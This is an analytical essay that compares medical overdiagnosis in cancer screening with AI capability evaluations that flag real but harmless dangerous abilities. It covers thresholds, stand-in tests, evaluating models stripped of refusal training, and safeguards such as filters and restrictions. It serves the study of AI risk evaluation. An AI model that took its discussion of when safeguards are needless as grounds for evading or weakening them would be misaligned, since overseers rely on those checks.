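# Overdiagnosis as a model for AI evaluations that flag harmless capabilities

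## What is overdiagnosis, and how does it differ from a false positive?

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm if left undetected. The term is used in medicine, especially in cancer screening, where doctors look for tumours in people who feel well. Some of the tumours they find meet every pathological criterion for cancer but would never have made the patient ill. These patients gain nothing from the diagnosis and may have a breast or prostate removed because of it.

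AI developers now do something that resembles medical screening. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone do things like break into computer networks or work with a dangerous pathogen. A positive result can lead them to restrict what the model does or who may use it. Some positive results may be like the harmless tumour, in that the test correctly measures a real ability, but one that would never have contributed to any harm. No published work appears to develop this comparison in full, so much of the AI side has to rest on inference. That makes it worth getting the medical side right first, including the parts on which doctors and philosophers of medicine still disagree.

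### Errors of the test and harmless disease

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, in the hope of catching a disease early enough to treat it. A screening test's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. A test with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten people who have the condition. A test with 95% specificity flags one in twenty people who don't have it, and each of those results is a false positive.

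Doctors can usually expose a false positive with further testing, such as a biopsy in which the pathologist finds no cancer. Further testing doesn't rule out cancer in an overdiagnosed patient, whose tumour meets the pathological criteria for it. Welch and Black (2010) stress this difference in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, a review that many later papers quote for its definition. They trace the confusion to the word "cancer" itself. A medical dictionary could once define cancer as "a neoplastic disease the natural course of which is fatal", which was largely accurate when patients saw a doctor because they already had symptoms. Early detection finds a much more varied set of growths, some of which stop growing or shrink. A cancer diagnosis now mostly describes cells at one moment and is a poor predictor of what they will do.

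Overtreatment, which is distinct from both overdiagnosis and false positives, is treatment that brings no benefit, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. *Overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) mentions rare cases in which surgeons removed part or all of a woman's breast after an abnormal mammogram, then found no malignancy in the tissue. These women had a false positive and were overtreated, but they were not overdiagnosed, because there was no disease to diagnose. Doctors also often correctly diagnose a middle ear infection that is troubling a child, then prescribe antibiotics that do not help. This is overtreatment without overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis can also occur without overtreatment, as when a doctor finds a harmless tumour and only monitors it.

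### Two routes to the same result

Welch and Black describe two ways a real disease can turn out to be harmless. First, it may never progress, or may regress. Some tumours outgrow their blood supply, the immune system contains others, and some are not aggressive to begin with. Second, the disease may progress so slowly that the patient dies of something else before it causes symptoms.

The second route depends on the patient as much as on the tumour. Welch and Black describe an interaction between the cancer's size at detection, its growth rate, and the patient's other risks of dying. A tumour that would take fifteen years to cause symptoms is an overdiagnosis in a man with eight years to live, but may be well worth finding in his son. Even a fast-growing cancer can be an overdiagnosis if doctors find it when it is tiny or when the patient is very frail.

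The concept of overdiagnosis has not always covered patients who die of something else before their disease causes harm. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015), in *Screening and overdiagnosis*, report that the original definition was based only on the disease, and that the patient's remaining lifetime was added later, as screening spread. The philosopher of medicine Bjørn Hofmann would remove that addition. In *Back to basics*, Hofmann (2019) argues that overdiagnosis depends on how likely the condition was to become harmful, so a patient's death in a car crash before the cancer shows does not turn the diagnosis into an overdiagnosis after the fact. This objection is persuasive for accidents that nobody could foresee, but weaker for a patient of ninety, whose short life expectancy is known at diagnosis and should be part of any forecast of harm.

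Doctors cannot tell at the time of diagnosis which patients are overdiagnosed, so they tend to treat everyone they diagnose. Welch and Black observe that a person can be confirmed as overdiagnosed only if that person is never treated and dies of another cause.

Widespread overdiagnosis also requires a supply of silent disease and some activity that detects it. Welch and Black cite a Finnish study of 101 autopsies in which pathologists sliced the thyroid gland at 2.5-millimetre intervals and found at least one papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer, in 36% of the adults. Many of the tumours were smaller than the gap between slices, and the investigators estimated that with thin enough slices they might find one in nearly everybody. The lifetime risk of dying of thyroid cancer, or of having it spread, is about 0.1%. In South Korea, thyroid screening multiplied diagnoses but left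 deaths essentially unchanged. Detection can also be accidental, since a scan for one complaint often reveals an abnormality elsewhere, which doctors call an incidentaloma.

### Why a better test does not solve the problem

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening, 200 of them have the condition, and it would go on to harm 50 of those 200. The test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and it detects harmful and harmless cases equally well.

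Of the 9,800 people without the condition, 490 (5%) get a false positive. Of the 200 who have it, 180 get a correct positive. The condition would have harmed 45 of these 180, and the other 135 are overdiagnosed. A perfect test, with 100% on both measures, changes these numbers as follows.

| Result | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 490 | 0 |
| Overdiagnoses | 135 | 150 |
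| Findings of harmful disease | 45 | 50 |
| Harmful cases missed | 5 | 0 |

The perfect test is better. It spares 490 people a false alarm and finds five dangerous cases that the other test missed. But it also produces fifteen more overdiagnoses, and under either test, 75% of the people correctly diagnosed with the condition have a harmless form of it.

Suppose *N* people are screened, a share *p* of them have the condition, and a share *h* of those cases would cause harm. A test with sensitivity *s* then yields *N × p × s × h* findings of harmful disease and *N × p × s × (1 − h)* overdiagnoses. The ratio of overdiagnoses to harmful findings is *(1 − h) / h*, which is 3 in the example. It doesn't depend on sensitivity, which scales both counts equally, or on specificity, which affects only the people without the condition. The ratio is probably higher in real screening programmes. A slow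 tumour stays detectable for years, while a fast one can appear and cause symptoms between two appointments, so periodic screening tends to find a disproportionate number of slow ones.

Accuracy alone cannot remove overdiagnosis. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test establishes whether a condition is present, whereas overdiagnosis comes from not knowing how the condition will develop, which Hofmann calls prognostic uncertainty. His example is localized, low-grade prostate cancer, which has only about an 18% chance of progressing to manifest disease or suffering over twenty years or more. A biopsy can confirm that a patient has such a cancer without showing whether it will progress.

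A different kind of test would help, one that separated the 50 harmful tumours from the 150 harmless ones. Brodersen and colleagues point out that if a new biomarker could do this without error, telling a patient with a harmless tumour that he had cancer would count as a misdiagnosis. The 150 results under the perfect test are overdiagnoses because the condition is defined as "having this kind of tumour". If it is redefined as "having a tumour of this kind that will cause harm", the same 150 results become false positives. The line between overdiagnosis and a false positive therefore depends on how the condition is defined, and it can move as knowledge improves.

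### Overdetection and overdefinition

In the example, the test changed and the definition of the disease stayed the same, but overdiagnosis can also result from a change in the definition alone. Brodersen and colleagues therefore divide overdiagnosis into two kinds. Overdetection happens when a sensitive test finds real but harmless instances of a condition, as when high-resolution scans reveal tiny blood clots in the lung that may need no treatment. Overdefinition happens when the criteria or the threshold for the condition are set too wide.

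In their example of a threshold, doctors lower the cutoff for high blood pressure from a systolic reading of 150 to 130. Many more people then count as having a disease, though their arteries haven't changed and no reading was wrong. These new patients are by definition at lower risk than the old ones, so the same treatment helps them less. A drug that cuts stroke risk by a quarter would prevent five strokes among 100 people whose risk is 20%, but on average only half a stroke among 100 people whose risk is 2%. The side effects do not shrink in proportion. Drug marketing can also widen criteria more loosely, by recasting ordinary bad sleep or passing sadness as illness.

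Much overdiagnosis happens when medicine treats a risk as a disease. The commentary *Overdiagnosis, medicalisation and social justice* (2016) describes a shift in diagnosis from detecting "what is" to detecting "what might be", which creates a group of people who have a measurable abnormality and are waiting to see whether they become ill.

Rogers and Mintzker (2016), in *Getting clearer on overdiagnosis*, made nearly the same distinction two years before Brodersen and colleagues, using different terms. Their maldetection corresponds to overdetection. Even with a "gold standard" test, nobody can tell harmful cases of a disease from harmless ones at the time of diagnosis, as with thyroid cancer. Their misclassification corresponds to overdefinition and occurs when the threshold is set so that many people without harmful disease receive the diagnosis, as they argue has happened with chronic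 kidney disease. Brodersen's overdefinition is broader, since it also includes the medicalising of everyday unhappiness. Rogers and Mintzker also concede some overlap between their own two types, since a lower threshold lets in more cases whose future is hard to predict. The distinction is still useful because overdetection calls for better knowledge of how the disease behaves, while a committee can reverse overdefinition by moving the threshold back.

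### The individual's fate, or the balance of benefit and harm

Most published definitions of overdiagnosis depend on what would have happened to the patient without the diagnosis, but some do not, and the word has also been used more loosely. In *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition*, Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2015) complained that people used it both in the narrow sense and for every kind of excess in medicine. They proposed "too much medicine" for the broad sense.

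Carter, Degeling and colleagues (2016), a group with several of the same members, then tried to define the narrow sense properly in *A definition and ethical evaluation of overdiagnosis*. They set three conditions, which apply to a population rather than to a single patient. The first is that clinicians, or people testing themselves, are identifying and labelling a condition. The second is that a relevant professional community would accept the label as correct. The third is that the label, or the treatment that follows from it, has an unfavourable balance of benefits and harms.

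The second condition requires a diagnosis to be accepted as correct rather than to be true, and the authors give a historical argument for this. Doctors have understood diabetes as a disorder of carbohydrate metabolism, then as a fault of the pancreas, then as a problem of regulating glucose, and each conception came with its own test. A diagnosis was therefore correct by the standard of its day. The authors conclude that in the early days of a technology, before any standard exists, nobody may be able to tell overdiagnoses from false positives.

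The third condition replaces the patient's fate with the balance of benefits and harms, because Carter and colleagues argue that fate can almost never be observed. Suppose two women each have a mastectomy for early breast cancer found by screening. Perhaps one would have died of the cancer and the other of a heart attack within five years, but no one will ever know which. Researchers can rarely apply a definition based on fate to a person, so Carter and colleagues want one that works on aggregates and can guide policy. The same paper grades overdiagnosis by blame, calling it "tragic" when the people responsible meant to help and could not have avoided the harm, "misdirected" when they meant to help but could have avoided it, and "predatory" when they could have avoided it and were mainly serving themselves.

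The two definitions can give very different counts for the invented screening programme. Suppose that treatment saves 30 of the 45 people with harmful disease and leaves each of the other 135 with a sore arm and a lost afternoon. The programme has produced 135 overdiagnoses if we judge by fate, but none if we judge by balance, because diagnosis does much more good than harm in that population. Now suppose instead that treatment helps nobody and makes everyone sick for a month. The count by fate is still 135, but every diagnosis of the condition is now an overdiagnosis by balance, including those of the 45 people whom the disease will go on to harm.

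Rogers and Mintzker, in *Casting the net too wide on overdiagnosis* (2016), objected that Carter and colleagues' definition of overdiagnosis "may fail to map current usage". They noted that the definitions Carter and colleagues had collected from the literature were remarkably consistent on one point, that the condition would not have harmed the patient. Hofmann objected that the definition makes a question about diagnosis depend on the quality of treatment. In their response to the commentaries, Carter and her co-authors accepted that whether overdiagnosis occurs depends partly on how effective treatment is, and that an overdiagnosis can become a beneficial diagnosis as medicine improves. They did not regard either consequence as a problem, and replied that a definition limited to harmless disease fails to capture the full range of cases.

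The argument resumed five years later, with some of the positions changed. In a letter titled *Re: Hofmann et al.*, Gram, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) defended defining overdetection by what happens to the person, rather than by whether diagnoses do more harm than good on balance. In their *Authors' reply to Grundtvig Gram et al* (2021), Hofmann, Reid, Rogers and Carter answered that Gram and colleagues' approach also depends on weighing benefits against harms, because it counts a lowered threshold as overdefinition only when there is no evidence of improved outcomes, and improved outcomes are benefits. They added that measuring overdiagnosis also requires a value judgment, since someone has to decide how much non-progression is enough to call a diagnosis an overdiagnosis.

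The reply seems right about overdefinition. Whether a threshold is too wide depends on what treatment achieves on either side of it. But this does not make the balance-based definition more useful, least of all for a comparison with AI. Whether a finding would ever have led to harm is a separate question from whether acting on it was wise, since a precaution can be sensible even if nothing would have gone wrong without it. The fate-based definition keeps these questions separate, while the balance-based one combines them. The drawback of the fate-based definition, as Carter and colleagues identified, is that fate is very hard to observe.

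### Capability evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

The capability evaluation is the AI counterpart of the screening test. It tests what a model can do, and the evaluations discussed here test for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as attacking computer systems or giving practical help with biological weapons. Some evaluations are sets of difficult questions with known answers. In others, the model works through a long task in a closed environment, such as breaking into a practice network that the testers built. A third kind compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only the tools they would otherwise use, such as a search engine and textbooks. The difference in their performance is called the model's uplift.

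Testers commonly try to get the best performance out of a model. They may give it software tools and many attempts. They may also use a version without the training that makes it decline dangerous requests, because a refusal would hide an ability that a determined user might later bring out.

A score means little until someone compares it with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a government requires extra safeguards. These thresholds are often stated in words, and one might read, roughly, "able to give substantial help to a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon". Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators pick stand-in tasks and decide what result would count as reaching the threshold. Suppose a developer writes a hundred questions about failed laboratory experiments, finds that working virologists answer 40 correctly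 on average, and decides that a model has reached the threshold if it matches them. A model then scores 55. If the questions had leaked into its training data and it was recalling the answers, the finding is a false positive, because the model lacks the ability. If the model can diagnose failed experiments, the measurement is correct, but it does not by itself show that the model could give substantial help to someone making a weapon. Developers tend to weigh several tests together, and a developer may also treat a threshold as reached because its tests could not rule the ability out.

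A positive result triggers safeguards, which are measures that limit a model's use or misuse. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or add filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. It can also restrict the sensitive abilities to vetted customers or delay the release. Developers often combine several of these measures.

A safeguard false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a nursing student's question about how a vaccine works. Such an error doesn't show whether the evaluation that led to the safeguard was right about the model. A restriction can prevent only marginal harm, which is harm that occurs with the unrestricted model and would not have occurred without it. If an attacker would have found the same instructions in a library, the harm he causes with them is not marginal, even if he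 asked the model first.

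## How do doctors measure overdiagnosis when no single case can be identified?

Once a tumour has been treated, doctors can't find out what it would have done if left untreated, so they can never confirm that a treated patient was overdiagnosed. They can sometimes rule it out, for example when the cancer comes back and kills the patient.

When a treated patient stays well, the patient and the family tend to assume the treatment worked. Welch and Black describe a "popularity paradox", in which the more overdiagnosis a screening programme causes, the more people believe they owe it their lives. Survival statistics also mislead. If doctors start diagnosing many people whose cancer would never have killed them, the proportion of patients who survive goes up, even if nobody lives longer.

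Doctors can learn more from patients who go untreated. In Japan, a national programme screened babies for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, and diagnoses among children under one rose almost fivefold. Some doctors became suspicious and offered 17 couples the option of watching their baby's tumour instead of treating it. Eleven couples accepted, and in all eleven babies the cancer regressed. These are among the very few individual cases of overdiagnosis that anyone has observed. But the doctors made the offer only for small tumours that were doing no obvious damage, so researchers can't use these cases to estimate what share of all the detected tumours was harmless. They have to study groups to estimate that share.

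### Counting undetected cancers at autopsy

Autopsies like those in the Finnish thyroid study show how many cancers go unnoticed. Welch and Black call this undetected disease the reservoir, and compare it with a person's lifetime risk of dying from the cancer or having it spread. Let *a* be the percentage of people with a detectable cancer and *b* the percentage who will die of it or have it spread. If doctors found every cancer in the reservoir, the probability that any one of them was an overdiagnosis would be *(a − b) / a*.

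| Cancer | Reservoir (*a*) | Lifetime risk of death or spread (*b*) | *(a − b) / a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, ages 50–70 | 36–100% | 0.1% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Prostate, men over 60 | 30–70% | 4% | 87–94% |
| Breast, women 40–70 | 7–39% | 4% | 43–90% |

The wide range for breast cancer is partly due to how thoroughly pathologists examined the tissue. Across seven autopsy series, they examined anywhere from fewer than ten to more than 200 slices per breast. Pathologists also disagree about which small abnormalities count as cancer.

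Welch and Black regard the percentages in the last column as lower bounds because the formula assumes that every dangerous cancer comes from the reservoir, when some start later. However, it also assumes that doctors find the whole reservoir, and no screening programme comes close to that. A mammogram is much less thorough than examining 200 slices under a microscope, and the tumours it finds are larger and presumably more dangerous than those it misses. Autopsies therefore show how much overdiagnosis is possible, but not how much a particular test produces.

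### The excess that remains after a trial

A randomised trial can estimate the amount of overdiagnosis more accurately. Researchers randomly choose who is invited to screening, so the two groups should develop about the same number of cancers. The screened group has more diagnoses at first because screening finds some cancers early. Once screening stops, the control group should catch up as its cancers start to cause symptoms. If a gap remains after enough time, the extra diagnoses are probably cancers that would never have come to light without screening.

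The best-known example comes from the Swedish city of Malmö, where a mammography trial of 42,283 women aged 45 to 69 began in 1976. Zackrisson, Andersson and colleagues (2006), in *Rate of over-diagnosis of breast cancer 15 years after end of Malmö*, followed the women until the end of 2001, fifteen years after the trial ended. While only the invited group had screening, doctors diagnosed 741 breast cancers in that group and 591 in the control group, an excess of 150. By the end of 2001, the totals were 1,320 and 1,205, and the excess had shrunk to 115. The original excess can be read as 35 early diagnoses that the control group later matched and 115 overdiagnoses.

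Turning 115 into a percentage requires a denominator, and the choice makes a large difference.

| Denominator | Overdiagnosed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,205 cancers in the control group by 2001 | 10% | How much did screening add to the total number of diagnoses? |
| 741 cancers in the invited group during the screening period | 16% | If I am invited to screening and then diagnosed with cancer, how likely is it to be an overdiagnosis? |
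| About 477 of those 741 that screening detected | 24% | If a mammogram finds my cancer, how likely is it to be an overdiagnosis? |

Zackrisson and colleagues reported the 10% figure. In *Ramifications of screening for breast cancer*, a letter to the same journal, Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2006) objected that it understates the risk. Women in both groups kept developing cancer after screening stopped, so the 1,205 grows with every year of follow-up and the percentage falls, even though the same women were overdiagnosed. They preferred the last denominator, because a woman who notices a lump herself is not overdiagnosed and including her lowers the percentage. Their choice seems right for a woman deciding whether to have a mammogram, but a health department that wants to know how many additional cancer patients a programme creates might reasonably prefer the first figure.

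The estimate also depends on the length of follow-up. Stopping the count at an excess of 150 would have put overdiagnosis at 31% of screen-detected cancers instead of 24%. Follow-up has to last until the slowest tumours in the control group have caused symptoms or the women have died of something else. In Malmö, about 60% of the women who were 55 to 69 at the start had died by the end of follow-up. Welch and Black also describe a trial at the Mayo Clinic that screened for lung cancer with chest X-rays and sputum tests. After six years the screened group had 143 lung cancers and the control group had 87. Ten more cancers surfaced among the controls over the next five years, but the gap did not narrow in the sixteen years after that. The remaining excess of 46 was about half of the 90 cancers that screening had detected, even though most people think of lung cancer as fast and lethal.

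From 1990, the younger women in the Malmö control group, who had been 45 to 54 at the start, were also invited to screening. Both groups could then accumulate overdiagnoses, so the difference of 115 between them does not measure the total. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* cites a review of eight mammography trials in which an excess persisted where the controls were not screened, while trials that later screened their controls showed no evidence of overdiagnosis.

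Zackrisson and colleagues therefore drew their main conclusion from the older women, whose controls were never invited to screening. In that group the excess fell from 114 cancers to 82. Dividing 82 by the 438 cancers found in the older invited women during the screening period gives 19%, slightly more than the 16% for the whole trial. But this group is smaller than the whole trial, and the invited women's rate of breast cancer was only 10% higher than the controls'. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1% lower to 22% higher, so even about 25 years of data from the trial's cleanest comparison could not quite rule out chance.

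The same trial also suggests that screening saved lives. In the invited group, 212 women died of breast cancer, compared with 274 in the control group. That is 62 fewer deaths, or roughly one death avoided for every two women overdiagnosed.

### Newer estimates for breast screening

The Malmö trial took place decades ago, and researchers can't easily repeat its comparison in a country where most women now have access to screening. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort* (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical model instead. It drew on the records of 35,986 American women who had their first mammogram between 2000 and 2018. The records show which cancers were found at a screening visit and which appeared between visits. Because this pattern depends on how long tumours stay silent, the researchers could use it to estimate how often silent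 tumours arise, how long they take to cause symptoms, how many never progress, and how many a mammogram misses. They then used life tables to calculate how often a woman would die of something else before her tumour caused symptoms.

For women screened every two years from 50 to 74, the model gave an overdiagnosis rate of 15.4% of screen-detected cancers (95% interval 9.4% to 26.5%). Tumours that would never have progressed contributed 6.1 percentage points, and deaths from other causes contributed 9.3. The rate rose from 11.5% at the first screen to 23.6% at the last, mainly because older women are more likely to die of something else.

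The share of tumours that never progress is the least certain part. The model's estimate is 4.5% of all silent cancers, with an interval from 0.1% to 14.8%. The interval is wide because a tumour that grows very slowly and one that will never grow look much the same over a few years of records, and about half the women had only one mammogram.

An older dispute about models of this kind concerns their reliance on lead time, the interval between detection by screening and the point at which symptoms would have led to a diagnosis. In *Estimation of lead time and overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, a letter about an earlier Swedish analysis, Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) pointed out that an overdiagnosed tumour would never have reached that later point. If researchers include these tumours when they estimate the average lead time, the estimate is too long, and the correction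 for early diagnosis also removes some of the overdiagnosis. Ryser and colleagues partly meet this objection by allowing for tumours that never progress. They in turn object that simple counts of excess cancers give inflated estimates except under conditions that studies rarely meet.

Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues (2022) reached a lower estimate in an English study, *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme*. They compared the screening histories of 57,493 women with breast cancer and 105,653 women without it. Women who choose to attend screening may have a higher risk of breast cancer to begin with, so the study had to separate that risk from the effect of screening. Women whose last screen was more than nine years earlier still had 5% higher odds of a diagnosis than women who had never attended. The researchers reasoned that screening could hardly raise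 the number of diagnoses after so long, so the 5% must reflect differences between women who attend and women who don't. Correcting for this small difference cut their estimate of overdiagnosis by more than half, from 9.5% of screen-detected cancers to 3.7%, with an interval from 0.8% to 17.4%. The 5% was itself uncertain enough that the true difference could have been zero.

According to Ryser and colleagues, published estimates for breast screening run from 0% to 54%, partly because researchers use different definitions and denominators. The Malmö, American and English figures are closer together, at 24%, 15% and 4%, when all are given as shares of screen-detected cancers. They support the view that mammography overdiagnoses some women, but they differ too much to show how often.

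### Rising diagnoses and steady deaths

Researchers can also look for overdiagnosis in a population by comparing trends in diagnoses and deaths. If a dangerous cancer is becoming more common, deaths should normally rise with diagnoses, as they did for one type of oesophageal cancer. In the United States, diagnoses of thyroid cancer more than doubled over thirty years, from 4.9 to 10.6 per 100,000 people, while the death rate hardly changed. Welch and Black take this pattern as a sign of overdiagnosis. It could also arise if dangerous thyroid cancer had become more common and treatment had improved just enough to offset the additional deaths, but they find that coincidence unlikely.

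The death rate is essential to this argument because the number of diagnoses proves little by itself. Stacy Carter, who led the group that defined overdiagnosis by its balance of benefits and harms, made this point in *Overdiagnosis: An Important Issue That Demands Rigour and Precision* (2017). She was replying to the claim that intellectual disability was not overdiagnosed in the Netherlands because diagnoses had not increased. Carter argued that a stable rate is compatible with too few diagnoses or too many, and that only data on benefits and harms can show which. Her argument follows from her definition. Under the fate-based definition, researchers don't need to weigh benefits and harms, but a stable rate is still ambiguous because doctors may have been finding the same number of harmless cases every year.

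A rising diagnosis rate is also ambiguous. *Beyond Overdiagnosis* (Druszcz, Łapińska and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons why thyroid cancer diagnoses might rise while deaths stay level, including better treatment, changes in how pathologists classify tumours, and more complete cancer registries. It also notes that advanced cases and tumours larger than four centimetres have become more common. Better detection of tiny tumours can't easily explain that, so some of the increase may reflect more actual disease, perhaps because of obesity or pollution. The review still treats overdiagnosis as the main cause.

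Researchers can test these explanations by comparing groups whose risk of harm is already known. When Japanese researchers screened people for lung cancer with CT scans, they found it in 11.5 per 1,000 smokers and 10.5 per 1,000 people who had never smoked. Smokers are at least fifteen times as likely to die of lung cancer. If most of the detected tumours had been dangerous, the researchers should have found far more tumours in smokers.

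### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea had the most dramatic rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses, followed by an equally unusual fall. The national screening programme that began in 1999 did not include the thyroid, but ultrasound was cheap, and women often had their thyroid scanned when they went for breast screening. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that the diagnosis rate rose tenfold between 1999 and 2012, from 6.3 to 63.4 per 100,000. An earlier study by Ahn and colleagues, summarised in *A decade of thyroidology*, found that regions with more thyroid screening had more diagnoses.

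*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) followed the national figures through the peak. Doctors diagnosed 15,943 adults with thyroid cancer in 2006, 44,174 in 2012, and 25,165 in 2015, while deaths stayed between 300 and 400 a year. About 93% of patients had surgery, and each year 14% to 21% of new cases led to a complication such as a paralysed vocal cord or damage to the glands that regulate calcium.

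The fall is better evidence of overdiagnosis than the rise. A change in medical practice could plausibly cut a cancer's rate by 45% in three years, as happened between 2012 and 2015. Obesity or pollution could not, though either might slowly make a cancer more common. The Korean Thyroid Association had recommended limits on needle biopsies in 2010, and in 2014 a group of doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, drawing wide media coverage. *Decreasing trends* correctly stresses that the decline began before this controversy, but the early decline was small. In Kang and colleagues' figures, the rate fell from 115.0 per 100,000 in 2012 to 110.5 in 2013, then to 81.7 in 2014 and 63.5 in 2015. (Their rates are higher because they cover only adults and adjust for age differently.) The early decline may have come more from fewer biopsies than from fewer scans, since the share of adults who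 reported recent thyroid screening was still rising slightly in the 2014 survey.

Kang and colleagues also compared thyroid cancer rates by income. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, yet the death rate was slightly higher among the poorest. The richest were also more than twice as likely to have had a thyroid scan. This pattern could also arise if wealthier people got more cancer and better treatment, so the researchers checked lung cancer and stroke, which doctors are less likely to overdiagnose. For both, people with high incomes had fewer diagnoses and fewer deaths. This makes it more likely that wealthier Koreans had more thyroid cancer diagnoses because they had more scans.

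A later study, *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), grouped 434,228 patients by year of diagnosis. Deaths from thyroid cancer fell from 1.94 per 1,000 person-years among patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 among those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. The researchers suggested that doctors might have cut back too far and might now be missing some high-risk patients.

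However, these are death rates among diagnosed patients, and they can rise even if no more people die. During the boom, tens of thousands of patients with harmless tumours lowered the death rate. When doctors stopped diagnosing many such tumours, the remaining patients were sicker on average. In Kim and colleagues' data, diagnoses fell from 91.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. If all the missing diagnoses were of harmless tumours and the number of deaths stayed the same, the death rate per patient would rise by a factor of about 1.8. The reported rise was about 3.6, so this effect alone is not enough to explain it.

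Some of the rest may come from unequal follow-up. The study ended in December 2019, so it followed patients diagnosed in 2018 for two years at most, and those diagnosed in 2013 for six or more. The most aggressive thyroid cancers kill quickly, so a short follow-up includes many of those deaths but leaves out most of the safe years that would lower the average. When Kim and colleagues looked only at the first year after diagnosis, which is a fairer comparison, deaths were lowest among patients diagnosed from 2012 to 2014, and the periods before and after were similar to each other. This is roughly what one would expect if the peak years had added many harmless cases.

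None of this rules out missed cancers. Kim and colleagues had no data on tumour stage, which could have shown whether doctors were finding dangerous tumours later than before. They acknowledge that earlier studies found thyroid cancer deaths in the general population still falling in the late 2010s. If Korean doctors had become too reluctant to diagnose the disease, that death rate should eventually rise, but this could take many years because thyroid cancer usually grows slowly.

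## What would an overdiagnosed AI capability be?

Doctors can estimate overdiagnosis because they broadly agree on what the disease is, what harm it does and how long a patient might live with it. AI models have no agreed equivalents. The table lists the closest counterparts, all of which are inferences.

| Medicine | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, such as a tumour | Capability | Nobody can look at a capability directly |
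| Diagnostic criteria | Capability threshold | Some thresholds already refer to harm |
| Symptoms or death | Real-world damage | The damage falls mostly on third parties |
| The patient's remaining life | The model's period of use | Some models may never go out of use |
| Treatment | Safeguards | Most safeguards leave the capability in place |

Evaluators have to infer a capability from what the model does, whereas a pathologist can examine a tumour under a microscope. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". It separates having the capability from displaying it on a given occasion, and evaluators see only the display. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that people often present benchmark scores as direct measurements when they are inferences,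 and show that reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

Some tumours grow without anyone's help, but a capability normally does damage only when someone uses the model for a harmful purpose. Whether it leads to harm therefore depends on what those people want and what other resources they have. The capability can also change after the test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that what these systems can do depends on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. A model that falls short of a threshold in the laboratory might reach it a year later because someone has built better software around it.

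A slow tumour that is harmless in an old man can be dangerous in a younger one, who probably has longer to live. For an AI model, the equivalent of remaining life is how long the model stays in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after a year or two. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely. Flagging an ability that would take five years to cause harm could therefore be overdiagnosis if the model is withdrawn before then, but not if its weights are public.

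Medical screening and AI evaluation also differ in who is harmed and who benefits. A woman who has a breast removed after screening suffers the harm of the operation, but she is also the person it might save. When a developer restricts a model, the people who lose a useful tool are mostly not the people an attack would have hurt, so no one person can weigh the harm against the benefit as a patient can. However, a developer can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless, while the removal of a thyroid is permanent.

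### Which capability the threshold names

Thresholds are the hardest part of the analogy to match. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, in which the High level means capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Reporting that an ability meets this threshold when it adds nothing to that risk is a false positive. But overdiagnosis is still possible, because an ability can raise the risk of a disaster that never happens, just as a low-grade prostate cancer puts a man at risk even if it never spreads.

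Evaluators have to use stand-in tasks for such a threshold, and these may not measure the capability that the threshold names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, which stands in for building a bioweapon with a model's help. Suppose a model is excellent at the test but useless to an amateur in a laboratory. Evaluators would be right to report only that it can answer such questions. If they reported that it can help an amateur build a weapon, the result would be a false positive, because the model lacks that capability even if they marked every answer correctly.

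### A definition

A positive result is a false positive if the evaluators report a capability that the model lacks. It is an overdiagnosis if the model has the capability at or above the threshold, but marginal harm over a stated period would be zero without the restriction. This adapts the fate-based definition from medicine. Let *c* be the model's true level of the capability, *t* the threshold, and *M(T)* the marginal harm over a period *T* if the developer imposes no restriction. When evaluators report that the model has reached the threshold, there are three possibilities:

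- *c < t*: a false positive.
- *c ≥ t* and *M(T) = 0*: an overdiagnosis.
- *c ≥ t* and *M(T) > 0*: a correct finding of a harmful capability.

An invented example shows why the definition needs both a time period and a comparison with a world without the model. An evaluation finds that a model can write working attacks on an old type of hospital server. Over the next two years, criminals use the model to break into five hospitals. Without it, they would have bought the same code online and broken into the same hospitals, so the marginal harm is zero and the finding is an overdiagnosis over those two years. In the third year, the police arrest the people selling the code. Three more criminals, who now have no alternative, each use the model to break into a hospital. Over three years, the marginal harm is three break-ins, so the finding is no longer an overdiagnosis.

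Someone therefore has to fix the period in advance. Otherwise a developer could choose one short enough to make every restriction look needless, and an opponent could choose one long enough to make every restriction look justified. Fixing the period also deals with Hofmann's complaint about luck. A sound finding shouldn't become an overdiagnosis because the company happens to retire the model early for commercial reasons. The natural choice is how long the developer expects the model to be in use at the time of the decision, though published weights may stay in use indefinitely.

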